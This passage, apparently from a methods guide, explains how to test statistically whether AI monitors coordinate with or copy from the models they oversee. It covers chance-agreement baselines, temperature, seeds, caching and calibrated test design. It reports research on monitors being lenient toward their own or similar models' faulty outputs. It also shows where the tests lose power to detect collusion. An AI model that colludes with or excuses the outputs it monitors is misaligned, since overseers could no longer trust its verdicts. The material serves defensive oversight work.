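Calculating false agreement requires knowing which outputs are faulty. Gorbett and colleagues offer a partial substitute for cases where nobody has checked. They give both models a claim and its opposite, such as "61 is smaller than 72" and "61 is larger than 72". If both models accept both claims, they must share an error, and researchers can count it without knowing which claim is true. This gives a lower bound on shared errors because it misses every case in which both models accept the false claim and reject the true one. After the researchers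 corrected for the models' tendency to say yes, the method found 30–78% of the false agreements in the models' written verdicts, depending on the dataset.

### Similarity scores and significance tests

Researchers who compare models often report a similarity score instead of a p-value. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, proposed a widely cited one called Chance Adjusted Probabilistic Agreement, or CAPA:

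κₚ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A score of 0 means two models agree as often as independent models of the same accuracy would, and 1 means they agree completely. A negative score means they agree less often than independent models would.

For k-option questions, chance agreement is a₁a₂ + (1 − a₁)(1 − a₂)/(k − 1), where a₁ and a₂ are the average probabilities the two models give to the correct option. Two models that are 80% accurate on four-option questions would agree by chance on 65.3% of them (0.64 + 0.04/3). If they actually agree on 80%, their score is (0.80 − 0.653)/(1 − 0.653), or 0.42.

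CAPA counts two wrong answers as disagreement if they differ, whereas an older measure, error consistency, counted them as agreement either way. The two measures are identical for approve-or-reject verdicts.

CAPA measures how large the excess agreement is, whereas a significance test measures how unlikely that excess would be by chance. The table shows the difference for two models with a CAPA score of 0.42, where the test uses the same chance agreement as CAPA.

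| Questions | Expected matches | Actual matches | CAPA | Standard deviations above expectation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 16.3 | 20 | 0.42 | 1.5 |
| 100 | 65.3 | 80 | 0.42 | 3.1 |
| 1,000 | 653 | 800 | 0.42 | 9.7 |

The similarity is the same in every row, but the significance depends on the length of the test. A report on suspected coordination should therefore give both, since a long test can make a small, harmless excess in agreement look overwhelming.

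Both numbers are misleading if chance agreement is poorly defined. CAPA assumes that wrong options are equally attractive, so it will usually be positive even for models that had no contact. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) uses a more demanding baseline. It estimates how often other models' wrong answers coincide on each question, then tests whether a given pair shares wrong answers more often than that. With this baseline, agreement on popular wrong options no longer counts as similarity, but agreement caused by shared training still does.

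To get observed agreement for CAPA, Goel and colleagues multiply the probabilities that two models give to each option and add up the products. The GBT copying index calculates a match probability the same way. If those probabilities are accurate, the result is how often the two models would match if each drew its answers independently. CAPA counts anything above the accuracy baseline as similarity, but a coordination test should include all of it in the null model, because two models with similar probabilities will match often without any contact.

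### Leniency towards a model's own work

Similar models also judge each other favourably. Goel and colleagues had nine judges mark the free-text answers of 39 models without a reference solution. One judge, Qwen2.5-72B, marked 71% of the answers from the smaller Qwen2.5-7B as correct, but only 67% of those from Llama 3.1 70B, which was more accurate on the multiple-choice version of the test (51% against 41%). Every judge gave higher marks to models that resembled it more, even after the researchers controlled for accuracy.

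A judge can overrate another model without favouring it, because a judge that believes a wrong answer will mark it as correct when the other model gives it. Kim and colleagues found the same effect when they used one model's answers as the key for marking the others. Every model used as the key overstated the accuracy of weaker models, especially those from its own company, because it accepted the errors it shared with them.

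Leniency towards a model's own outputs is harder to measure, because a strong model may prefer its own answers on merit. *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges* (2026) points out that counting how often a judge picks itself cannot separate leniency from merit. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), a medical study, instead compares how different judges rank the same answer. Every judge ranked its own answer more favourably than outside judges did, and favoured answers from its own model family by about as much. Showing the judges which model had written each answer reduced the bias by about 8%, so hiding the names would not have removed it.

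*Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* reports contrary evidence from an experiment in which judges evaluated selections made by themselves or other models, without any of the stylistic cues found in a model's own writing. The judges initially scored their own selections higher, but the difference was no longer significant after controlling for the quality of the selections and the severity of each judge. Familiar choices alone apparently did not produce a preference.

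Judges may be lenient towards their own outputs partly because they recognise them. Pombal and colleagues asked judges to guess which outputs were their own. They measured a self-preference ratio, which is 1 for a judge that treats its own outputs like anyone else's. On coding tasks, the ratio was 1.88 for outputs that judges correctly recognised. This does not prove that recognition causes the leniency, because the outputs a model recognises may also be the most typical of it, and so the most likely to contain its typical mistakes. They also tested whether judges prefer text that they find predictable. Among the most predictable outputs, the ratio was still 1.48 on coding tasks, but only 1.03 on medical ones.

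The strongest evidence for a causal effect comes from experiments that keep the output fixed. In *Self-Attribution Bias*, Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026) had ten models rate actions such as code changes, either in a new conversation or later in the conversation where the model had produced them. Models tended to rate the same action as safer or more correct in the original conversation. In a new conversation, their ratings separated working from faulty code almost perfectly, scoring 0.99 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing. The score fell to 0.92 when a model rated its code in the next turn, and to 0.89 when it wrote and rated the code in a single response. In one setting, a monitor was five times as likely to approve an insecure change.

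The effect was much weaker when another model had written the action, and telling a model that it was the author made little difference by itself. Khullar and colleagues think the cause is probably different from that of deliberate collusion, although the consequences are similar. In an own-fault comparison, the analyst should therefore present every output in a new conversation. Otherwise, the monitor may look lenient towards its own model only because it is continuing the conversation in which it wrote the faulty output.

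## How temperature changes chance agreement

Two instances of one model can agree often without any contact because they draw their answers from the same probabilities. The rate of agreement depends on temperature, the sampling setting that makes a model's choices more varied when high and nearly fixed when low. If an analyst builds the null model at a different temperature from the one the suspected pair used, the test can raise a false alarm or miss copying.

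### The match probability for identical instances

Suppose two instances have the same weights, prompt and settings, and neither influences the other. If each picks option v with probability pᵥ, both pick it with probability pᵥ². The match probability is the sum over all the options:

m = Σᵥ pᵥ²

This is the GBT formula with the same probabilities for both respondents. For an item with three options that have probabilities 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, m = 0.49 + 0.04 + 0.01 = 0.54.

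Temperature enters through the way a language model produces probabilities. The model gives each possible next token (a word or part of a word) a score, z. If each option is a single token, the probability of option v at temperature T is

P(v) = exp(zᵥ/T) / Σₕ exp(zₕ/T)

Since exp(z/T) equals exp(z) raised to the power 1/T, changing the temperature from 1 to T means raising each option's original probability to the power 1/T, then dividing by the total so they add up to one. At T = 0.5 the power is 2, so probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 become 0.49, 0.04 and 0.01. Dividing by their total, 0.54, gives 0.907, 0.074 and 0.019.

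| Temperature | Option A | Option B | Option C | Match probability | Expected matches on 50 such items |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.52 | 0.28 | 0.20 | 0.39 | 19.5 |
| 1 | 0.70 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.54 | 27.0 |
| 0.5 | 0.91 | 0.07 | 0.02 | 0.83 | 41.5 |
| Approaching 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 50.0 |

Other sampling settings also affect chance agreement. *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) describes top-k sampling, which allows only the k most probable tokens, and top-p sampling, which allows only the most probable tokens whose combined probability reaches p. With top-p at 0.8, the model in the example could choose only A or B, and the match probability at T = 1 would rise from 0.54 to 0.65.

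If the two instances have different temperatures, the analyst has to multiply their probabilities for each answer and add the products, as in the ordinary GBT formula. If one instance runs at T = 1 and the other at T = 0, the first answers A 70% of the time and the second always does, so m is 0.70.

Different prompts can matter even more. Garcia-Lorite and Merino (2026), in *A Distributional Framework for Behavioral Characterization and Risk Management*, asked Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, a small Google model, to name the best music album ever, 50 times under each condition. At T = 0.8, it chose *The Dark Side of the Moon* 90% of the time and *Abbey Road* 10%. When the conversation first gave the user's nationality as American, it chose them 36% and 64% of the time, respectively. Two instances that weren't told the nationality would match 82% of the time, but if only one was told, they would match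 only 39% of the time. A policy model and its monitor normally have different prompts, so the sum of squares may greatly overstate how often they would agree by chance.

### A null model from the wrong temperature

Suppose an analyst estimates the option probabilities at T = 1, but the operator runs both instances at T = 0.5 to make their answers more consistent. On 50 items like the one above, the null model predicts 27 matches with a standard deviation of 3.52. Two isolated instances at T = 0.5 would average about 41 matches, 4.1 standard deviations above that prediction. The exact p-value for 41 matches is about one in 31,000.

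An average pair at T = 0.5 would therefore look like a clear case of copying. At a threshold of one in a thousand, the analyst would flag any pair with at least 39 matches, and about 87% of isolated pairs at T = 0.5 would reach that number.

Assuming too low a temperature can hide copying. If the instances ran at T = 2, an isolated pair would average 19.5 matches. Copying 20% of the answers would raise the average to about 25.6, still below the 27 that the null model predicts.

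### Why a low temperature hides copying

Getting the temperature right prevents these errors, but it does not make every temperature equally useful. Suppose the copier takes a share c of its answers from the source, chosen at random from N items with the same match probability m. Copying adds a match only where the two would otherwise have disagreed, so the expected number of extra matches is cN(1 − m). Without copying, the standard deviation is √(Nm(1 − m)). Dividing the first quantity by the second gives the expected shift in standard deviations:

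shift = c √(N(1 − m)/m)

The table applies this to a copier that copies 20% of its answers. The last column gives the number of items needed for an expected shift of 3 standard deviations. If the analyst also sets the threshold at 3 standard deviations, they would catch about half of such copiers.

| Temperature | Match probability | Shift on 50 items | Items needed for a shift of 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
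| 2 | 0.39 | 1.8 | 145 |
| 1 | 0.54 | 1.3 | 265 |
| 0.5 | 0.83 | 0.6 | 1,100 |
| 0.2 | 0.996 | 0.09 | 57,000 |

When m is 1, the copier would have given the source's answer anyway, so copying adds no matches. The standardised index is then undefined, because the observed count equals the expected count and the standard deviation is zero, so the formula divides zero by zero.

Coordination could still be visible in the answers themselves. Suppose two instances at T = 0 would both reject an output in isolation but approve it when they coordinate. They match either way, so the match count doesn't change, but an analyst who compared their answers with those of isolated instances would see that both verdicts had changed.

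Running only one instance at T = 0 avoids the worst of the problem. In the example with the other instance at T = 1, m is 0.70 and the shift on 50 items is 0.9.

An operator could also raise the temperature to make the test more powerful, but this changes the system under test. By the same formula, a monitor that misses a particular fault 70% of the time at T = 1 would miss it 84% of the time at T = 0.5 and always at T = 0. If the monitor misses a fault 30% of the time at T = 1, it would always catch that fault at T = 0. Miss rates from different temperatures are therefore not comparable, which matters for the own-fault comparison.

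High temperatures can also make responses unusable. *Expressing Social Emotions* (2026) compared models' numerical ratings at temperatures from 0.2 to 2.0. One model's scores stayed largely stable, but it strayed from the requested format more often as the temperature rose. Another model, Phi, returned almost no usable responses at the higher temperatures.

### How often models repeat their answers

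How much temperature matters depends on how evenly a model spreads its probability across the possible answers. In *The Non-Determinism of Small LLMs*, Pinhanez, Cavalin and colleagues (2025) asked models the same four-option general-knowledge questions ten times each. The models had to answer without reasoning first. The table shows the share of questions on which each model gave the same answer at least nine times.

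| Model | T = 0.3 | T = 0.7 | T = 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 53% | 25% | 11% |
| DeepSeek 7B | 74% | 49% | 34% |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | 79% | 62% | 50% |
| Qwen2.5 72B Instruct | 96% | 91% | 87% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 98% | 96% | 94% |
| Mixtral 8x7B Instruct | 99% | 98% | 98% |

Temperature greatly affected the small models but had very little effect on the larger ones. Llama 3.3 70B was consistent even when it was wrong. At T = 1, its most common answer was wrong on about 20% of the questions, and on roughly four-fifths of those it gave the same wrong answer at least nine times. Two isolated instances would therefore share most of their mistakes even at that temperature, so coordination would add few shared errors for an index to detect.

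Ding's data make it possible to estimate match probabilities on harder questions. Fifty-three members of a graduate computer science course each sampled 50 answers at T = 1 to every question assigned to them. For each set of 50, Ding calculated C, the share that gave the most common answer. The match probability must lie between C² and C. It is at least C² because two instances both give the most common answer with probability C². It is at most C because, whatever answer one instance gives, the other gives the same answer with probability no higher than C.

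On four-option science questions, C averaged 0.89 for GPT-4.1, so the average match probability was between about 0.79 and 0.89. On mathematics questions with a thousand possible answers, C averaged 0.46, so the average match probability was between 0.21 and 0.46. If the match probability were 0.79 on every science question, a monitor that copied 20% of its answers would produce a shift of 3 standard deviations after about 850 questions. On the mathematics questions, the same shift would take fewer than 200.

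The order of the options affects these figures. Ding gave the models 48 of the science questions with the options in three different orders. GPT-4.1's most common answer was the same across all three orders on only 56% of the questions, and GPT-4.1 mini's on 35%. Suppose a model always chooses one answer in half of the orders and another answer in the other half. Two instances given the same order always match, but if each gets its own random order, they match only half the time. An analyst who shuffles the options separately for each instance in the suspected pair must therefore do the same for the isolated pairs.

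Temperature can greatly change how often two instances of a model agree, even when the model's benchmark score stays the same. *Blind Men and the Elephant* (2026) tested four models on 1,094 questions at T = 0 and T = 1, and the share of questions with complete answers changed by less than half a percentage point. That result does not show that agreement was equally stable. Suppose a model answers two-option questions and has a 70% chance of being right on half of them and a 30% chance on the rest. At T = 1, it is right half the time, and two instances give the same answer on 58% of questions. At T = 0, it is right on all of the first group and wrong on all of the second, so it is still right half the time, but two instances give the same answer on every question.

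### Models that reason before answering

The temperature formula applies to individual tokens. If a model answers with a single letter, the option probabilities are also token probabilities, so an analyst can rescale them. A model that reasons first chooses hundreds or thousands of tokens before its final answer, and temperature affects each of those choices.

The sum of squares still gives the match probability if the analyst uses the frequencies of the final answers. But the analyst can no longer rescale frequencies measured at one temperature to get those at another. Suppose a model's reasoning can start in three ways. One has probability 0.4 and always leads to answer A, while the other two have probability 0.3 each and always lead to B.

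| | Share answering A | Share answering B | Match probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| T = 1 | 40% | 60% | 0.52 |
| T = 0.5, from rescaling the final answers | 31% | 69% | 0.57 |
| T = 0.5, actual | 47% | 53% | 0.50 |
| T approaching 0, actual | 100% | 0% | 1 |

Here, lowering the temperature at first makes the two instances agree slightly less. As the temperature approaches zero, the model settles on A, although B was the more common answer at T = 1. Rescaling would have predicted B.

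Measured frequencies can also depart from the formula. In the album experiment, the share choosing *The Dark Side of the Moon* was 90% at T = 0.8, 88% at T = 1.3 and 82% at T = 2. Rescaling the T = 0.8 figure would give 79% at T = 1.3 and 71% at T = 2. With 50 runs at each setting, sampling error might explain the gap. The gap would matter considerably in practice, because the match probability at T = 2 is 0.70 using the measured frequencies and 0.59 using the rescaled ones.

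The safest approach is to measure final-answer frequencies at the temperature the suspected pair will use, from repeated runs of isolated instances.

### Services that fix or hide the temperature

Many services no longer let the user choose a temperature. In *GPT-5 models*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, a user reported that requesting a temperature of 0.2 produced an error because only the default of 1 was allowed. According to a user-compiled table in another thread there, *Request for Compatibility Matrix*, OpenAI's reasoning models generally accept no sampling settings, though GPT-5.2 accepts them when its reasoning is off.

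Anthropic's recent models have similar restrictions. Claude Fable 5.1 accepts only the default temperature, according to the documentation for LiteLLM, a tool that gives developers one interface to many companies' models. Users also cannot turn off the model's reasoning, according to Anthropic's guide to it, so the rescaling formula would be unreliable even if they could change the temperature.

An ignored temperature setting is harder to notice than a rejected one. OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to other companies' models, ignores temperature settings for one Claude model instead of returning an error, according to its *Claude 5 Sonnet Migration Guide*. Suppose an analyst requests T = 2 to gain power, but the service uses T = 1. On the 50 items in the earlier example, the analyst would expect 19.5 matches, but an isolated pair would average 27, which is 2.2 standard deviations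 higher even without any copying.

Monitors from different companies may also need different temperatures. *EduArt* (2026), a benchmark of art-history questions, reports setting the temperature separately for each provider, with Google's Gemini models kept at 1 because lower values reportedly made their output worse. Even at the same temperature, two models' answers can vary by different amounts, since one model may put nearly all its probability on a single answer while the other spreads it across several.

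If the temperature is fixed, an analyst can run the test without knowing it, by measuring how often pairs of isolated instances agree. That measurement applies only while the temperature stays the same, and a provider could change it without telling anyone. Running the isolated pairs during the same period as the suspected pair reduces this risk.

How the analyst codes the outputs can affect chance agreement as much as temperature does. In *Validating Formal Specifications with LLM-generated Test Cases* (2025), GPT-5 did the same task three times at its fixed temperature. For 33 of 43 software requirements, it produced the same number of valid test cases each time, but the test cases could differ. An analyst who compared only the counts would find far more matches than one who compared the test cases.

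### Why outputs still vary at temperature zero

In theory, a model at T = 0 always picks the most probable token, so two identical instances given the same prompt always match. In practice, their outputs can differ because computers round numbers, so the order of additions inside a model can slightly change its scores. For example, an ordinary computer evaluates (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ as 0, but 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) as 0.1.

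According to Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, the order changes mainly because servers process requests in batches. Batch size depends on how busy the server is, and the software adds numbers in a different order for different batch sizes. The lab asked one of Alibaba's Qwen3 models 1,000 times at T = 0 to write about the physicist Richard Feynman and got 80 different texts. All 1,000 responses began with the same 102 tokens, then 992 gave his birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City". After the lab made the order of additions independent of batch size, all 1,000 responses were identical.

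The most common text appeared 78 times, so two of these outputs would be identical less than 8% of the time. But they would give the birthplace in the same words 98% of the time, and would always match if an analyst coded both wordings as correct. Rounding therefore affects exact text much more than it affects coded answers.

Fu, Martínez and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Reproducibility*, measured how rounding differences affect token probabilities. They ran four models 50 times on each prompt, using four types of AI chip. Probabilities near 0 or 1 hardly changed, while those between about 0.1 and 0.9 varied noticeably. Changing the temperature never changes which option is most probable, but rounding can if two options are nearly tied.

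Above temperature zero, rounding differences that are independent between instances do not change the match probability, as long as the analyst uses each option's average probability. At temperature zero, they can lower it on near-ties. If rounding makes each of two options the top choice half the time, the match probability on that item is 0.5 instead of 1. Rounding is more likely to change a token during long reasoning, and one changed token can alter all the reasoning that follows.

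Rounding could also be a common cause of agreement. Two requests in the same batch have the same batch size, so they may round in the same way and resolve near-ties identically. An isolated pair run at different times would not share a batch. Unless the isolated and suspected pairs run under similar server conditions, an analyst could mistake the resulting difference in agreement for coordination.

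Some server software can remove the variation between repeated runs. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) reports on a deterministic mode for SGLang, a program for running language models. In normal mode, a small Qwen3 model produced between 1 and 18 different outputs per 50-trial test. In deterministic mode, it produced only one distinct output in each test. The average slowdown was about 34%. Deterministic mode makes experiments easier to repeat, but at T = 0 it also raises the match probability to exactly 1, so copying cannot increase the match count.

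### Shared seeds and cached responses

Sampling above temperature zero uses random numbers, which software generates from a starting value called a seed. If two instances use the same seed, their choices may not be independent even if they never communicate.

According to LMSYS, SGLang uses the seed to generate a random number for each candidate token, adds it to that token's score, and picks the token with the highest total. The random numbers follow a distribution that gives each token the right probability of being picked. At any given temperature, though, the same seed and input produce the same token every time.

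Default settings can create this situation by accident. In deterministic mode, SGLang uses a seed of 42 unless the user supplies another. Two instances with the same prompt would then match on every item, even at T = 1, where the analyst might think they were independent. vLLM, another program for running models, has a default seed of 0, so separate runs can give the same results above temperature zero, as its *Reproducibility* page explains, although the software doesn't guarantee this.

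A shared seed can also increase agreement between instances with different prompts. Suppose the policy model's option probabilities are 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, and the monitor's are 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. If they sample independently, they match with probability 0.49. If the software adds the same random numbers to both sets of scores, they match with probability 0.89, because a number that favours an option for one instance also favours it for the other. This effect depends on how the software generates its random numbers, so an analyst should give each instance a different seed and record the seeds.

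Caching has a similar effect. A service that stores complete responses may answer a repeated prompt with a stored response instead of sampling a new one. Pinhanez and colleagues avoided closed commercial services partly because those services might have undisclosed caches. Many servers save time by storing only the model's calculations for a prompt, but this is less of a concern because the model still samples a new answer.

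Response caching can look exactly like copying in the match count. If a cache gives both instances the same response on a randomly chosen share s of the items, the match probability becomes s + (1 − s)m, the same as for a copier that takes a share s of its answers. A cache that affects 20% of items would therefore shift the index as much as the copier in the earlier table.

An analyst can test for shared seeds and caches by having isolated instances write long responses above temperature zero. Independent sampling would almost never produce the same long text twice, so identical responses suggest a shared seed or a cache. Different responses are weaker evidence of independence, because a service might cache some prompts and not others. Garcia-Lorite and Merino opened a new connection with no earlier context for each run, but they point out that nobody can verify statistical independence through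 a closed service.

Adding a different meaningless string to each prompt should defeat a cache that matches exact prompts. The isolated pairs need such strings too, since even irrelevant text can change a model's answers. The isolated pairs should also use the same seed and caching rules as the suspected pair. Otherwise, two instances that an operator launched together with the default seed could look coordinated compared with isolated pairs with different seeds.

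## Building and running a calibrated test

A calibrated test measures chance agreement on isolated instances of the models under test, instead of predicting it with a formula designed for exam candidates. It takes seven steps:

1. Fix the items, prompts, settings and hypothesis in advance.
2. Sample isolated instances repeatedly on every item.
3. Use those samples to estimate each item's match probability.
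4. Check the false-alarm rate on new isolated pairs.
5. Insert known copying to measure power.
6. Randomly assign pairs to contact or isolation, and compare their match rates.
7. Correct for the number of pairs tested.

All the steps use the same invented example, in which a developer gives 400 items to instances of one model. As in the temperature examples, an isolated instance chooses among three answers with probabilities 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, so isolated pairs match on 54% of items on average. Two instances that could exchange messages match on 240 items, or 60%.

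### Fixing the design in advance

An analyst who can change the items, the coding or the threshold after seeing the answers can nearly always find some version of the test that flags a pair. To prevent this, a plan written beforehand should specify the items, the coding of answers and refusals, the prompts, the model version, the sampling settings, the number of samples, the statistic and the threshold. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, committed a protocol to the project's repository before each experiment in a series on how cheating spreads among AI agents. Each protocol fixed the design, sample size, main outcome, comparisons and analysis code, and gave a predicted range for each hypothesis.

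The analyst should also log the model version and the time of every run. The main samples that Ding analysed have no such log, so a version change could account for some of the differences between runs. Ding later repeated one comparison with a logged version and found the same general pattern.

If coordination seems likely only on certain items, the analyst should name them in the plan. Suppose two monitors coordinate on 40 items about security flaws and match on all of them. Over the full 400 items, this adds about 18 matches, or 1.8 standard deviations. On the 40 items alone, the same 18 extra matches equal 5.8 standard deviations. The second figure is valid only if the analyst chose the 40 items beforehand.

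### Measuring chance agreement

The analyst runs isolated instances on every item, with the same prompts and settings as the suspected pair. Sampling each of the 400 items 50 times produces 20,000 answers.

The simplest way to estimate an item's match probability is to count how many pairs of samples match. Suppose ten samples contain six As, three Bs and one C. The As form 15 matching pairs and the Bs form 3, so 18 of the 45 possible pairs match, and the estimate is 0.40. If option v appears nᵥ times in K samples, the formula is

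m̂ = Σᵥ nᵥ(nᵥ − 1) / (K(K − 1))

*Finite-Resolution Information from Collision Statistics* (Gates, 2026) shows that this estimate is unbiased. Each pair of independent samples matches with the probability being estimated, so the average over pairs has that probability as its expected value.

Adding up the squares of the observed frequencies overestimates the true match probability m, even though m is itself a sum of squares. For the same ten samples, it gives 0.36 + 0.09 + 0.01 = 0.46, which is too high. The squares count each sample's comparison with itself, which is always a match. With K samples, the result is on average m + (1 − m)/K instead of m. *Optimal Rényi and Logarithmic Additive Functional Entropy Estimation* (Adibi and Krysta, 2026) removes the same bias when the number of samples is random.

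The table shows how much this matters in the example, where the correct expected number of matches is 216. The last column gives the standard error of the unbiased estimate.

| Samples per item | Expected matches from squared frequencies | Resulting score for a pair with 240 matches | Standard error of the unbiased estimate, in matches |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 252.8 | −1.3 | 4.9 |
| 10 | 234.4 | 0.6 | 3.3 |
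| 20 | 225.2 | 1.5 | 2.3 |
| 50 | 219.7 | 2.0 | 1.4 |

With five samples per item, an analyst who squared the frequencies would conclude that the contact pair agreed less than isolated instances do.

A policy model and its monitor usually have different prompts, so the analyst has to sample each role separately and count matches between the two sets. The resulting estimate needs no correction because it never compares a sample with itself.

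With the correct baseline, the contact pair has 24 more matches than expected. The standard deviation is √(400 × 0.54 × 0.46), or 9.97, so the pair is 2.4 standard deviations above the isolated rate. The exact p-value is about 0.009.

The excess also gives an estimate of how much one instance copied. Divided by the share of items on which isolated pairs disagree, it implies a copied share of

(0.60 − 0.54) / (1 − 0.54) = 0.13

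or 13% of the answers. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 3% to 23%. This calculation assumes that the copier chose items at random. If it copied only answers that it would rarely have given on its own, fewer copied answers would produce the same excess.

As with the K-index, using one average match probability for items that differ makes a pair look less suspicious than it is. If the match probability were 0.80 for half the items and 0.28 for the other half, the same pair would score 2.8, so the analyst needs an estimate for each item.

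### Checking the false-alarm rate

The analyst next runs the whole test on new isolated pairs. They have to be new because the baseline already fits the samples used to build it. Running them at the same time as the contact pairs exposes both to the same server conditions.

In the example, a 1% threshold requires 240 matches, so the contact pair would just reach it if it were the only pair tested. Of 300 isolated pairs, about three should reach it by chance. If 12 did, the threshold would almost certainly be too low, since a correct one would produce that many false alarms less than once in ten thousand tries.

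Dependence between items is one possible cause. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) gives the example of several questions about one passage, which may all be easy or all be hard for a model. In an answer-copying test, the risk depends on how the instances are run. If an instance answers each item in a new session with its own random numbers, and the analyst knows the match probabilities for two items, a match on one gives no further information about a match on the other. In a single long session, an instance may settle on one reading of a topic and apply it to every related item, so matches on those items may be dependent.

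The usual measure of this problem is the design effect, the factor by which dependence increases the variance:

design effect = 1 + (b − 1)r

where b is the number of items per topic and r is the correlation between items on the same topic. If the 400 items covered 20 topics with 20 items each, and r were 0.05, the design effect would be 1.95. The standard deviation would rise by 40%, and the contact pair's score would fall from 2.4 to 1.7.

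Even a tiny correlation within topics matters when each topic has many items. *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (2026) measured the design effect for differences between two models' scores on a benchmark with about 859 items per subject. The median was 1.88, which corresponds to a correlation of about 0.001. For one pair of models it was 31.5, because most of the gap between them came from particular subjects.

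According to *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* (2026), standard corrections for dependence tend to understate the uncertainty when there are few topics, and it is better to estimate the variation between sources from earlier results. An analyst can similarly use isolated pairs to estimate how much match counts vary. If the standard deviation for those pairs is 14 instead of the predicted 10, the analyst can use 14.

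The analyst can also set the threshold directly from the isolated pairs' scores. Mohsin and Rahman set the threshold for their collusion detector by sorting the scores of n honest cases in ascending order and taking the one in position (1 − α)(n + 1), rounded up, where α is the intended false-alarm rate. With 300 isolated pairs and a rate of 1%, the threshold is the 298th score, which is the third highest.

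This threshold works only if future honest cases resemble the ones used to set it. Mohsin and Rahman found that their detector no longer kept to its false-alarm rate when the prompts were worded differently, so they set the threshold using a wording left out of the detector's training data. An analyst who plans to reword a monitor's prompt should repeat the check with the new wording.

Testing at a strict false-alarm rate requires many isolated pairs. If none of 300 pairs raises a false alarm, the analyst can say with 95% confidence only that the rate is below 1%. Mohsin and Rahman used 3,894 honest cases to measure performance at a false-alarm rate of 0.1%, which allowed four false alarms.

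### Inserting known copying

A test that raises no false alarms may still fail to detect copying. To measure how often it detects copying, the analyst takes pairs of isolated instances and replaces some of one instance's answers with the other's, as Romero and colleagues did with exam candidates. The share of altered pairs that the test flags is its power at that level of copying.

In the example, with a threshold of 240 matches, the test would flag 30% of pairs in which one instance copied 10% of the answers, 52% of pairs in which it copied 13%, and 92% of pairs in which it copied 20%. It would flag only about 7% of pairs in which one instance copied 5%. If the developer needs to detect that little copying, the analyst should add items before running any suspected pair.

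The inserted copying should resemble the coordination the operator is worried about. If monitors might approve each other's favoured outputs, the analyst could change both verdicts to "approve" on a chosen set of faulty outputs. Random copying would give the wrong estimate of the test's power to detect this, because it spreads the changes over all the items.

Replacing answers in the recorded data tests only the statistics. To test the rest of the procedure, the analyst can openly give one of two isolated instances the other's answers to some items and tell it to use them. If the match rate doesn't rise, there may be a mistake in how the answers were coded or paired.

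### Randomly assigning contact

So far, the test compares a suspected pair with isolated pairs, which may differ from it in ways other than contact. Assigning contact at random removes these systematic differences. The analyst forms pairs of instances, chooses at random which pairs can communicate, and keeps everything else the same, including the prompts, the items and the server conditions.

Reading any message lengthens an instance's prompt and may change its answers, even if the message contains no information about its partner. The isolated pairs therefore need substitute messages. One solution is to give each isolated instance a message from an instance outside its pair. A higher match rate in the contact group than in the isolated group then comes from something specific to the partner's messages.

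Mohsin and Rahman show how easily superficial differences can mislead. They trained a simple classifier on message length, speaking position, number of messages and group size. It distinguished agents told to collude from ordinary agents with a score of 0.88, where 0.5 is guessing. The score fell to 0.54 when the comparison group was agents that had received the same instruction and refused.

Random assignment also makes it possible to pool pairs. Suppose the developer forms 24 separate pairs from 48 instances and allows 12 of them to communicate. The contact pairs match on 60% of items on average and the isolated pairs on 54%. The standard error of the difference is

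√((0.54 × 0.46 + 0.60 × 0.40) / (400 × 12)) = 0.010

so the difference is about 5.9 standard errors. A single pair with the same excess scored only 2.4.

The analyst can get a p-value without relying on this formula. There are 2,704,156 ways to choose 12 of the 24 pairs as the contact group. If contact had no effect, each would have been equally likely to produce the observed difference. The p-value is the share of these choices that give a difference at least as large as the real one. This permutation test doesn't require estimating the match probabilities or assuming that items are independent. It does require enough pairs, because with three in each group there are only 20 possible assignments and the p-value cannot be below 0.05.

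Both groups should answer the same items, so that differences between items cancel out. Averaging over repeated answers to each item also reduces the standard error. In an example with 164 questions, *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) gives a standard error of 4% for comparing two models on the same questions, falling to 1–2% with averaging.

Pooling can detect much smaller amounts of copying than a test of one pair can. If every contact pair copied only 2% of its answers, the match rate would rise by less than one percentage point. About 130 pairs in each group would still give an expected difference of 3 standard errors. But pooling is weak if only a few pairs coordinate. If just one of the 12 contact pairs had a match rate of 60% and the others stayed at 54%, the difference between the groups would be 0.5 standard errors. A pooled result also cannot identify which pairs coordinated.

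### Correcting for the number of pairs

To find a particular coordinating pair, the analyst may have to test every pair. Fifty instances form 1,225 pairs, and even if none of them coordinated, about 11 would have at least 240 matches.

The Bonferroni correction divides the acceptable chance of any false alarm by the number of tests. For an overall chance of 5%, each pair's p-value must be below 0.05/1,225, or about 0.00004. That corresponds to a score of about 3.9, or 256 matches. The contact pair scored 2.4, so the test does not flag it.

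The table shows how much power the stricter threshold costs.

| Share copied | Expected matches | Chance of a flag if testing one pair (240 matches) | Chance of a flag if testing 1,225 pairs (256 matches) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 216 | 0.9% | 0.004% |
| 10% | 234 | 30% | 2% |
| 13% | 240 | 52% | 6% |
| 20% | 253 | 92% | 39% |
| 30% | 271 | over 99% | 95% |

A pair that copied 13% of its answers would have an even chance of reaching the stricter threshold with about 1,070 items. If the developer has reason to suspect one pair before seeing any answers, it is better to name that pair in the plan and test only that one.

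Romero and colleagues use a less strict correction, which Benjamini and Hochberg published in 1995. It limits the expected share of false alarms among the flagged pairs, instead of the chance of any false alarm at all. The analyst ranks the p-values from lowest to highest and finds the last one that satisfies

pᵢ ≤ (i / number of pairs) × chosen rate

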